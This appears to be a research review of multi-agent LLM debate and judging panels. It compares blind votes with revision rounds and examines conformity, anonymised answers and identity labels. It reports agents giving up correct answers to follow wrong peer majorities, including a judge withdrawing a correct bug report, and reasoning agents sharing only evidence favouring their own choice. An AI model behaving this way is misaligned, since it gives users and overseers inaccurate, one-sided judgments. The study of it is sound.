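Showing judges their peers' reasoning raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points over showing them the verdicts alone (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1), so most of the agreement would have formed without the reasoning. The judges saw only short extracts, however, so this doesn't show that arguments hardly matter. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, saying that most reviewers thought the code was right.

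Since a second look alone produced most of the agreement, a blind *second* round wouldn't have preserved the judges' disagreement either. Judges changed a similar share of verdicts in every condition (10.4% to 11.8%), but the peer verdicts they were shown affected which way they changed them. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority. Showing random verdicts made the panel slightly less unanimous than a second look alone, because random majorities sometimes led judges away from the verdict they would otherwise have converged on.

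In Shu's control, the panel initially split on 159 pieces of code and ended up unanimous on at least 113 of them (71%). In the reflection control of Batra and colleagues, about 36% of the initially divided groups became unanimous. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of a second look on their own panel.

**Which cases the study lost.** Whenever the program couldn't read a verdict from one judge's response, Shu dropped that piece of code from the round and all later ones. After the first revision, 323 of the 600 pieces remained. The 277 that were dropped had been much more contested. The blind vote had been decided by one vote on 31.1% of them, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped pieces and 92.0% of the remaining ones.

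So the trajectory covers the easier half of the code. This affects the accuracy figures most, because the majority was already right 92% of the time and discussion had little to correct. The rise in unanimity looks more reliable. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, and when Shu left it out, unanimity among the remaining six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%. On a smaller set of 141 mathematics problems, one revision round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

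### Why one more vote rarely helps after discussion

An operator may want to add outside evidence to a panel, for example by replacing one judge's vote with the result of an automatic test. That replacement can change the outcome only when the panel is split by a single vote.

To see why, suppose a panel has an odd number of judges, k, and s of them vote "correct". The majority verdict is "correct" if s is at least (k + 1)/2 and "incorrect" if s is at most (k − 1)/2. These two thresholds are consecutive whole numbers, and replacing one ballot changes s by at most one. The replacement can therefore change the verdict only if s starts on one of the thresholds, where the two sides differ by exactly one vote. Conversely, if the margin is one, replacing a majority ballot with an opposing one always changes the verdict.

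Replacing one of seven judges can turn a 4–3 vote into 3–4, but it can only turn 5–2 into 4–3. Even a perfect test therefore can't correct a 5–2 mistake if it counts as just one vote.

Shu tried this with a partial test that ran a fifth of the checks on each piece of code. Putting its result in place of each of the seven judges in turn, on all 291 pieces, gives 2,037 substitutions. With the blind votes, eight of these changed the panel's verdict, every time from wrong to right. They came from two pieces of code with a 4–3 vote, each of which had four majority judges to replace. After any of the revision rounds, no substitution changed a verdict. (Two 4–3 votes were left after the first revision, but the test agreed with the majority on both.)

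Letting the test overrule the panel avoids the arithmetic, but the operator then needs a way to decide when to trust the test. Shu found that a rule letting the test overrule only close votes corrected two blind verdicts and did no harm. After the discussion, no suitable close votes remained. A rule that let the test overrule any verdict changed three after the discussion, two of which had been right.

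### What to do with the recorded first answers

Voting on the agents' first answers is the use of them that takes the least computation. In Shu's panel, three more rounds from seven judges improved on that vote by two cases out of 291.

The second use is to decide what to check. This checking should come before the agents see one another's answers or take a second look. Of the 600 pieces of code, 98 had a 4–3 vote, and the blind majority was right on 65.3% of those and 85.5% of the rest. Checking only the close votes would have meant examining 16% of the code and would have covered 34 of the panel's 107 mistakes. It would have missed the other 73, so votes with wider margins still need checking where mistakes are serious.

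The third is to keep the disagreement as a warning next to the final answer, preferably as a count ("five of seven agreed before discussion"). Among Shu's 291 pieces of code, the panel's blind verdict was wrong on 16 of 176 split votes (9.1%) and on 7.0% of unanimous ones. At least on these easier cases, a user could learn little from knowing only that an agent had disagreed. Close votes in the full set were far more informative, which is a reason to store the whole vote and each agent's reasons instead of a yes-or-no flag for disagreement.

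An operator who doesn't save the first answers can't easily recover them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found traces of the original reasoning inside models that had given up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but the traces were weaker by the third round. In a separate test, voting on answers read from inside the models after one round of debate was no more accurate than voting on the answers they stated. Saving the first answers as text is much simpler and works with any model.

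## When does discussion improve on a vote over the first answers?

After the blind round, the program can count the votes and take the result as the panel's answer. A revision round takes more computation and, in Shu's panel, removed nearly all the disagreement at once. It is worth running only if it makes the panel right more often, which it usually doesn't when every agent has the same information. Discussion helps more when the agents hold different pieces of evidence, because a vote can't combine them.

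### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five agents with a majority vote over five first answers. They used two small models and seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. Average accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
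| Vote over first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

This baseline is fair. It uses the same model and the same number of agents, and it needs far less computation than a debate.

Most of the vote's lead on Qwen comes from 100 arithmetic questions, so the averages exaggerate it. The vote got 99% of those questions right and the two-round debate got 76%. Without them, debate and voting are nearly level on Qwen (73.4% and 73.2%), though the vote stays 2.5 points ahead on Llama. In a smaller check with three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote on all four sets of questions.

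Several earlier studies had favoured debate. Choi and colleagues suspect this was partly because of how programs extracted the agents' answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when answers were extracted with an earlier study's method. When the agents had to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

### Why talking doesn't raise accuracy by itself

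Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose that five identical agents each start with ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. On average, three of the five agents will answer correctly. Each urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. More generally, if an urn holds A balls, a share p of them right, and there are n agents, the expected share after one round is

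(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

In a single debate, the share rises to 11/15 if all five agents happen to answer correctly and falls to 7/15 if only one does. Over many debates, the gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a *martingale*.

The theorem concerns each agent's chance of being right, but the benefit of voting comes from independent errors. In the example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five now draw from identical urns, and a new vote is right only 67.5% of the time.

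The result depends on strong assumptions. All the agents are identical and see one another's answers, and a wrong answer moves them as much as a right one, so better arguments have no extra influence. If right answers came with better reasons and each added two balls instead of one, three right answers and two wrong ones would raise the right answer's share from 6/10 to 12/18. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) similarly proves that if agents give more weight to confident answers, and confidence correlates with being right, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

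The experiments also support the theorem less strongly than they first appear to. Choi and colleagues show that the average agent's accuracy stays nearly flat over five rounds on most sets of questions, but their series seems to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while the arithmetic series begins at 54.0%. If the series does start after the first exchange, the biggest change was a drop in accuracy before it begins.

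Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the debate toward right answers. When they let every agent that reached the right answer keep it, Qwen's average rose above 82%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. In a version without that requirement, agents kept an answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This version reached 76.3% after two rounds, slightly less than the plain vote.

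### Debate against thinking again alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) instead compared debate with a control in which agents had no input from peers. In both conditions, ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and then voted. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects.

| Model | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, alone | MMLU subjects, debate | MMLU subjects, alone |
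|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard ended with far higher accuracy than any vote over the first answers could have reached, but the agents did at least as well when they tried again alone, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's other study. On the same questions, debate lowered the accuracy of Ministral's panel from 27.7% in the first round to 20.7% in the third, and agents that had a right answer gave it up 70% of the time.

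The control is a fair test of what peers add, but the set-up put debate at some disadvantage. The program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the part that would have persuaded another agent. A limit on answer length also hurt debate in an earlier run on the MMLU subjects. With a limit of 350 tokens, most of Ministral's debate answers broke off before the final line, and debate trailed the control by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to three points.

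Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a model that reasons at length before it answers, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. On 100 of the MMLU questions, the first vote was right 86% of the time. Having the agents reconsider on their own raised this to 87%, and debate raised it to 90%. The difference is only a few questions, but it suggests that debate's poor results may not apply to every kind of model.

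**Mixed teams.** In a further test, each panel had five agents from each of two models:

| Team and questions | Debate | Alone | Better single-model panel in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU subjects | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU subjects | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% |

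Discussion beat reconsidering alone in one of four cases. In that case, the mixed team did far better than a panel of either model alone, but the result didn't recur on the other questions.

One of the poor results is hard to interpret. On GSM-Hard, at least one agent in the team of Qwen and Llama was right in the first round on only 19.3% of the questions, compared with 39.7% for a panel of ten Qwen agents and 45.3% for a panel of ten Llama agents. The agents hadn't yet seen one another's answers, so debate can't explain the shortfall. These tests had only 100 questions per task and are weak evidence about mixed panels in general.

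### Discussion against a capable judge

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report a much more lopsided result. Five inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, the stronger model GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best one. The other three methods were:

- GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts without knowing which model had written each one.
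- An agent scored each draft against several criteria.
- Five agents each defended one draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o then picked the winner.

The baseline won 82.5% of the comparisons. The debate won 13.8%, the blind ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%.

This was not a fair test of discussion. GPT-4o both chose the baseline's answer and judged the comparisons, so the baseline's answer was one the judge already preferred. The ranking and scoring methods involved no exchange between agents. Even in the debate, agents argued for the draft they were assigned and never revised their own views. The four winning shares add up to about 100%, as if all four methods had competed on each question, but Kaushal and Singh describe separate comparisons with the baseline. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had written some of the drafts, agreed with GPT-4o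 68.4% of the time.

The result is still useful to an operator with access to a stronger model. Having that model choose among the first answers took about 6,400 tokens per question, compared with 15,900 for the debate. But the result doesn't show whether discussion beats a vote, because the comparison didn't include one.

### When each agent knows something different

In all these tests, every agent had the full question and no private information. Mansuri and colleagues instead used a *hidden profile*, a type of task psychologists devised in the 1980s for human groups. Each member has only part of the evidence, and the evidence they all share points to the wrong answer.

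In their version, a panel of five chooses between two job candidates. Every finding about a candidate is positive and counts equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings. In the hardest variant, the evidence looks like this:

| Findings | Better candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| In the briefing that everyone reads | 1 | 3 |
| In each agent's private notes | 2 | 1 |
| Visible to one agent before discussion | 3 | 4 |
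| All briefing and private findings together | 11 | 8 |

Each agent sensibly prefers the weaker candidate, who wins the first vote 5–0. No way of counting those votes can change the result. But an agent would switch to the better candidate after seeing only two more findings in that candidate's favor.

The other variants include one, two or three agents with enough private evidence to get the answer right alone. A vote over the first answers is a fair baseline here, but Mansuri and colleagues designed the task so that such a vote would fail in three of the four variants. An operator could also give all the findings to one agent and let it count them, an option the agents in the experiment didn't have.

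### The critical withholding rate

To explain when discussion can rescue a panel from a wrong majority, Mansuri and colleagues built a model in which each agent has a private view and a public answer. It rests on four behaviours:

- **Withholding.** An agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability c.
- **Internalising.** After doing so, it adopts that answer as its private view, with probability a.
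- **Reconsidering.** An agent that states its own view may reconsider it, and the more dissent it sees, the more likely this is.
- **Correcting.** An agent that reconsiders tends to reach the right answer.

The last two behaviours combine into a net correction rate, g. Suppose an agent whose peers disagree with it reconsiders half the time, and ends up with the right answer in 80% of those cases and the wrong one in 20%. Then g = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

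Now imagine a large group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, the right minority shrinks by a fraction c × a, because some of its members go along with the majority and then come to agree with it. The members who speak up prompt others to reconsider, although they may also talk themselves out of the right answer. The net gain from speaking up is (1 − c) × g. The minority grows if (1 − c) × g is larger than c × a, which means that c must be below a critical rate:

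c* = g / (g + a)

With g = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With a = 0.1, it is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If agents withhold their dissent half the time, the right minority shrinks by 10% per round when a = 0.5 and grows by 10% when a = 0.1. So a group can tolerate a lot of withheld dissent as long as its members privately keep their own views.

The critical rate describes a tipping point in a large group over many rounds, but most panels stop after two or three. Even at 10% growth per round, a small minority would need many more rounds than that to become a majority.

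### The test on nine models

Mansuri and colleagues ran 120 of the hiring tasks with each of nine models. The agents first answered alone, then had three rounds of discussion, and each agent could reveal one private finding per round. The researchers also collected each agent's private answer in every round. One version of the instructions asked for honest answers even when everyone else disagreed, another encouraged agreement, and a third added nothing.

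As the model predicts, the gain over the first vote was smaller in settings where withholding was further above the critical rate. To test whether withholding was the cause, the researchers used a program to set the public answers of four language models. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. When it published the private answers instead, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so publishing the private ones revealed little new dissent.

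**Why switching reasoning off helped.** Six of the models could run with reasoning switched off or, in one case, turned down to its lowest setting, and all six gained more from discussion that way. With reasoning on, the agents were generally more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well as in public, and they corrected fewer errors on balance. A higher a and a lower g both reduce the critical rate. Switching reasoning off did not consistently make the agents more outspoken.

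In most of the reasoning models' rounds that counted as withholding, the available evidence favoured the majority, so the agents were often following the evidence they could see. The measure of internalising can't distinguish an agent that gave in from one that found the evidence convincing. These results therefore don't show that reasoning makes agents more likely to give in.

Part of the problem was that reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice. If all five agents in the hardest variant did this, the panel would see eight findings for the weaker candidate and one for the better one, while ten more findings for the better candidate stayed in private notes. GPT-4o-mini used the evidence less well but shared more of the decisive findings, and it gained more from discussion.

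Instructions to answer honestly may not be enough. They reduced withholding, but the reasoning models still stayed above their critical rates because internalising had pushed those rates so low. Also, in the hardest variant, all five agents honestly prefer the wrong candidate, so they have no dissent to voice. They need to share the findings that count against their own choice, which none of the three instructions asked them to do.

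**Where the model falls short.** The pattern also held on two other benchmarks that split the evidence among agents, one of them on medical diagnosis. It was unclear on a third, whose questions take several documents to answer. The estimated critical rate there was zero, so the model predicted that panels would not recover from wrong majorities, but discussion still helped. The model tracks opinions but not evidence, and it underestimated how often panels recovered once agents shared their private clues. It also assumes that agents reconsider more often in proportion to the dissent they see, but in most settings they did not.

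### What remains when an agent gives in

An agent's private answer is another statement and may not reflect how the model arrived at its public one. In *Silent Dissent*, the researchers instead looked inside four open models. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The agent first answered correctly (Madrid), then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer (Rome).

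Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain. The researchers examined the agent as it began its second answer, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce. They checked how often the unmentioned country was among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. A score near 0 means no detectable trace. They also ran the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

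| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace when visible | Trace when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Many agents that said "Rome" were therefore still computing "Spain" internally. In the two Qwen models, pushing the internal activity toward the original country sometimes brought back the original answer. In the smaller one, this happened in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated country. The same push had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

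"Dissent" is too strong a word for this trace, which also appeared in agents that had never given a first answer. It may come from the model processing the question again rather than from an opinion the agent is holding back. A missing trace is also weak evidence, because the traces also faded when the researchers ordered an agent to give a particular answer. The peers were scripted, and the models could be tested on only the 3% to 9% of available facts that they had learned well enough.

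Hiding an agent's own earlier answer may matter more to a designer than the traces do. Three of the four models gave in more often when they couldn't see their earlier answer, which is a reason to keep it in the prompt during revision rounds. But every agent in this test started with the right answer, so the test can't show how often the same reminder would keep an agent from correcting a wrong one.

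### When revision rounds are worth having

The best reason to hold a revision round is that some agents have evidence others lack. If the operator can put all the evidence into one prompt, that is simpler than a discussion. If the material is too long, or belongs to organisations that won't hand it over in full, the agents have to talk. The program should then make each agent share its answer and its evidence, including any findings against that answer.

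If all the agents have the same information, discussion can improve on a vote only if something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. A calculation that others can repeat or a quotation they can look up might do this, but stated confidence often won't. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment on GSM-Hard, between 78% and 96% of the confidence scores were at the maximum of 100, and the scores had almost no relation to whether the answers were right.

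It also makes sense to discuss only the doubtful cases. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, have one agent answer first and consult others only if the probabilities behind its answer indicate doubt. This costs about 1.3 times as much as a single agent. They prove that the gain over that agent's own answer is at least

share of doubtful questions × chance that a consulted peer is right × improvement from seeing a right peer

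If 30% of questions are doubtful, at least one consulted peer is right on half of those, and seeing that peer's answer raises the chance of a right answer by 20 points, overall accuracy rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm when none of them is right. If it lowers the chance of a right answer by 20 points in those cases, the gain disappears.

Doubt alone is not enough to make discussion useful. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents debated only the questions on which they disagreed, and still gained nothing over each agent reconsidering alone. Before adding revision rounds, an operator should test the panel on a few hundred questions with known answers, comparing its accuracy after discussion with that of the first vote and that of a vote taken after each agent reconsiders alone. If discussion improves on neither, the panel should stop after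 the blind round.

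## Does hiding who said what stop agents from deferring to one another?

Anonymity doesn't stop a panel from converging. Shu's seven judges read unnamed verdicts in random order, and they still lost nearly all their disagreement in one revision round. What anonymity can do is remove reasons for following an answer that have nothing to do with its content. How much that helps depends on what the program hides:

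- **Which answer is the reader's own.** A standard debate prompt marks the agent's previous answer as its own. The program can instead list it among the others without attribution.
- **Which peer wrote which answer.** If "Agent 2" is the same agent in every round, readers can form an opinion of it. New labels in each round prevent that.
- **What kind of author wrote it.** The program can leave out model names, job titles, group membership and credentials.

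Hiding one of these leaves the others in view, and an experiment on "anonymisation" often tests only one.

### Hiding which answer is the reader's own

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether agents treat an answer differently when they know it is their own. Five copies of one model answered each question, and each copy then saw one peer's response next to its own. The standard prompt labelled the agent's own response "your most recent opinion" and the peer's "Agent Opinion 1". The anonymised prompt listed both responses as numbered agent opinions, in random order. Both prompts identified the peer only by a number, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of hiding names or credentials.

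The researchers looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. *Conformity* is the share of those cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than one because the agent may choose a third answer. The gap, conformity minus obstinacy, is positive when agents switch to their peers' answers more often than they repeat their own.

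A positive gap isn't necessarily a bias, since an agent may have had good reason to doubt its first answer. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues extended the urn model from *Debate or Vote*, in which an agent adds a ball for every answer it sees. Here the number of balls can depend on whose answer it is. Suppose that the agent starts with *a* balls for its own answer and *b* for its peer's, then adds *u* balls for its own and *v* for its peer's. If the urn then holds T balls in total,

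conformity = (b + v) / T

obstinacy = (a + u) / T

gap = (b − a) / T + (v − u) / T

The first part of the gap, the *belief difference*, reflects what the agent already thought of the two answers. The second, the *identity bias*, reflects only who gave them.

Suppose an agent starts with three balls for its own answer and two for its peer's. If it adds one ball for its own and three for its peer's, conformity is 5/9 and obstinacy is 4/9, so it is more likely to switch than not, even though it initially preferred its own answer. If it instead adds two balls for each, the figures reverse and it is more likely to keep its own answer. The gap, conformity minus obstinacy, is +1/9 in the first case and −1/9 in the second.

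The *Identity Bias Coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, or 2/9 (about 0.22) in this example. It is positive if the labels pushed agents toward their peers and negative if they pushed agents toward their own answers. The subtraction isolates the exact identity bias only if hiding the labels leaves the total number of added balls unchanged. If the agent had added just one ball for each anonymous answer, the coefficient would have been 0.25 instead of 0.22.

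For identical agents, the model predicts an average gap of zero once the labels are removed. Both responses come from the same language model answering the same question, so the agent's earlier belief is equally likely to favour either.

### What happened to the gap

The researchers tested five open models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), professional medicine questions from MMLU, sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the gap in the first revision round, with labels and then without:

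| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

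The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so labels usually made agents more likely to side with their peers. Qwen-32B changed most, on the medicine questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%.

Averaged over all 20 cases, the size of the gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07. That is a large reduction, but Choi and colleagues go too far in saying that anonymisation eliminates identity bias. Without labels, 12 of the 20 gaps were still larger than 0.05 in one direction or the other. On the medicine questions, Llama-8B went from favouring its peer's answer by 0.151 to favouring its own by 0.157. Chance may explain some of the remaining gaps, because each benchmark had only 198 to 300 questions and only the disagreements count. Writing style is an unlikely explanation,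 since copies of one model write alike.

Hiding the labels can also make agents more likely to switch answers. Mistral-7B held on to its mathematics answers when they were labeled as its own, and removing the labels raised its conformity from 23.3% to 30.2%.

The two prompts differ in more than their labels. The standard version gives the agent's own response, then the peer's, then an instruction to "consider these agents' opinions", which most naturally refers to the peer. In the anonymised version, the instruction covers both responses. Part of the pull toward peers that the coefficient measures may therefore come from asking the agent to consider its peer's opinion but not its own.

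In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, which also used Llama-3.1-8B, the "own answer" label made agents favour their own answers over their peers', and the position of the text hardly mattered. The wording of the instruction is therefore a plausible cause of the difference. An operator can't assume that a given model favours its peers, and should measure this with the prompt the panel will use.

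Choi and colleagues kept the text of the agent's earlier answer and removed only the label showing that it was the agent's own. *Silent Dissent* instead hid the answer itself.

### Does the panel get more answers right?

One of the paper's transcripts shows the intended benefit. Asked about a seven-month-old with persistent diarrhoea after enteritis, an agent correctly answered that the infant had a temporary deficiency of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer's reasoning also pointed to milk sugar, but the peer gave "fructose intolerance" as its final answer. When labels showed who had given each response, the agent worked out the right answer again, then mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong one. An agent given the same two responses without labels kept the right answer.

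The researchers checked how common this was by measuring *subversion*, in which an agent gives up a right answer for its peer's wrong one, and *correction*, the reverse. For Qwen-32B on the medicine questions, anonymisation reduced subversion by 64.3% and correction by 14.9%. In the other cases too, subversion generally fell by a larger percentage than correction.

These are relative reductions, and their effect on accuracy depends on the starting rates. Imagine 100 cases in which an agent and its peer disagree and one of them is right. The agent is right in 50 cases and the peer in the other 50. With two invented pairs of starting rates, the reported reductions give:

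| Starting rates | Right answers lost, labelled → anonymous | Wrong answers corrected, labelled → anonymous | Agents right afterwards, labelled → anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion 70%, correction 90% | 35 → 12.5 | 45 → 38.3 | 60 → 75.8 |
| Subversion 20%, correction 86% | 10 → 3.6 | 43 → 36.6 | 83 → 83 |

In the first row, anonymity prevents about 22 bad switches and about seven good ones. In the second, it prevents six of each. Given these reductions, anonymity helps as long as the labelled debate has fewer than 4.3 good switches for every bad one. A panel above that ratio would do better with the labels on.

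The first row is probably closer to what happened. Its two starting rates average 80% and its anonymised rates average 51%, close to the conformity the researchers measured for Qwen-32B. Even so, the panel's final accuracy may not rise much. If agents disagree with their peers in one case out of ten, 16 more right answers per 100 disagreements add only 1.6 percentage points to the average agent's accuracy, and a majority vote may already have corrected some of those errors.

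Choi and colleagues report final accuracy for three of the five models on all four benchmarks and describe it as largely unchanged. They also examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a correct answer with labels but lost it without them. In four, the agent gave its peers' responses equal weight and reached a wrong conclusion. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer.

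They offer a proof that anonymisation shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy, using the same argument as *Debate or Vote*, that an agent's belief in the right answer doesn't change on average. But the proof holds for any weights, equal or not, so in this model identity bias doesn't lower expected accuracy in the first place. Changing the weights lowers subversion and correction by the same number of percentage points, so the two effects cancel out, as in the second row of the table. If real agents behave more like the first row, they must be judging the content better once the labels are gone, which the model doesn't allow for.

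### More rounds, different roles and more peers

The researchers repeated the measurement in a second revision round, and the coefficient rose for all five models. Labels may therefore matter more in longer debates.

The paper also tested what it calls heterogeneous agents, which were five copies of one model with different instructions: a general assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On the medicine questions, anonymisation reduced Qwen-7B's gap from 0.457 to 0.083, and the coefficient was somewhat smaller than for agents without roles (0.374 against 0.408). The same was true of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. This test of roles provides little evidence about panels that combine models from different developers, whose agents differ in accuracy and writing style.

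Anonymity does not remove the influence of a majority when an agent has several peers. Suppose the earlier agent, with three balls for its own answer and two for another, sees four peers who all gave that other answer. It treats every response alike, adding two balls for each, including its own. The urn then holds five balls for its own answer and ten for theirs, so the agent adopts their answer two times out of three. With a single peer, it would have done so four times out of nine.

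Deferring to the majority isn't always a mistake, because four independent answers that agree are better evidence than one. But an agent reading five anonymous responses can't tell whether the four that agree are independent.

In the paper's experiment with Qwen-7B, the coefficient was smaller with four disagreeing peers than with one on every benchmark, even though, according to its main text, identity bias can compound as the number of peers grows. The coefficient was probably smaller because a large majority already moves the agent so far that labels have little further effect.

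All these measures treat agents as interchangeable and average over them. They show that hiding labels can reduce deference to peers on average, but not whether it stops one particular agent from deciding the panel's answers.

### How much of the pull needs a speaker at all?

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the peers as well as their labels. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, read a short block of text and answered again. In the main test, the block stated the same answer on six lines, and the researchers varied who appeared to be speaking. When the stated answer was wrong, it was the wrong option the model had rated most likely.

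| What the model read before answering again | Right answers lost after six wrong lines | Wrong answers corrected after six right lines |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same, from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people talking informally | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

When the models were only asked to double-check, they lost 10.3% of their right answers. Most of the switching in this experiment therefore didn't depend on who was speaking, and no form of anonymity would have prevented it. The stated answer had to be a real option, since the models lost only 15.2% of their right answers when the lines named an option that didn't exist.

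The table also shows a limit to what hiding credentials can achieve. Changing the labels from expert professors to numbered people reduces the loss of right answers by 22 points, but it also reduces the correction of wrong ones by 23. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) similarly found that authority labels make models more likely to choose the endorsed answer whether or not it is correct. Any extra weight given to an agent's view should therefore rest on evidence of past reliability.

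In a separate test by Hu and Qu on two of the models, six identical lines without a speaker overturned 74.7% of right answers, and six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. Repetition can thus be as persuasive as a real majority, which is a particular risk in anonymised debates. If an agent speaks three times and the program gives each message a new label, other agents may mistake one supporter for three. Showing only each agent's latest answer avoids this.

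The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a debate between stronger agents.

### Names, groups and credentials

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested labels that describe the author. Twelve open models each faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers had no group label, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and gave every peer a group label:

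| How the labels divided the agents | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Two meaningless colour groups | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model families | 16.4% (may be chance) | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (may be chance) |

Credentials had a larger effect. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were described as "safety-aligned", and 6.2% of the time when they were described as lacking that status.

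Removing a label can therefore raise conformity as well as lower it. A model follows its peers' wrong answer less often when it learns that they belong to another family than when it learns nothing about them. This looks like protection only because the majority in this experiment was always wrong. A meaningless colour label had the strongest effect, so the models weren't checking the answer more carefully, and they would presumably discount a correct majority from the other group too.

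One correct dissenter didn't help much either. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group. When agents can see group labels, a correction from an outsider may make them more likely to follow the wrong majority.

Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these differences. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%. It averaged 8.1% when the majority was labelled as the model's own group and 5.6% when it was labelled as the other group, and neither average was clearly different from the unlabelled rate. Hiding group labels may therefore matter much less for agents that reason before they answer than for agents that answer immediately.

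Agents can still favour their own group when group labels are hidden if each peer keeps a fixed name. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had agents deal with peers from two groups and later choose between candidates. Agents still favoured their own group when the labels were hidden, because their history showed each name's group. When the same candidates appeared under new random names, the favouritism fell to about zero on every model and in both tasks. The study measured favouritism rather than accuracy, but the lesson also applies to debates in which "Agent 2" is the same agent throughout.

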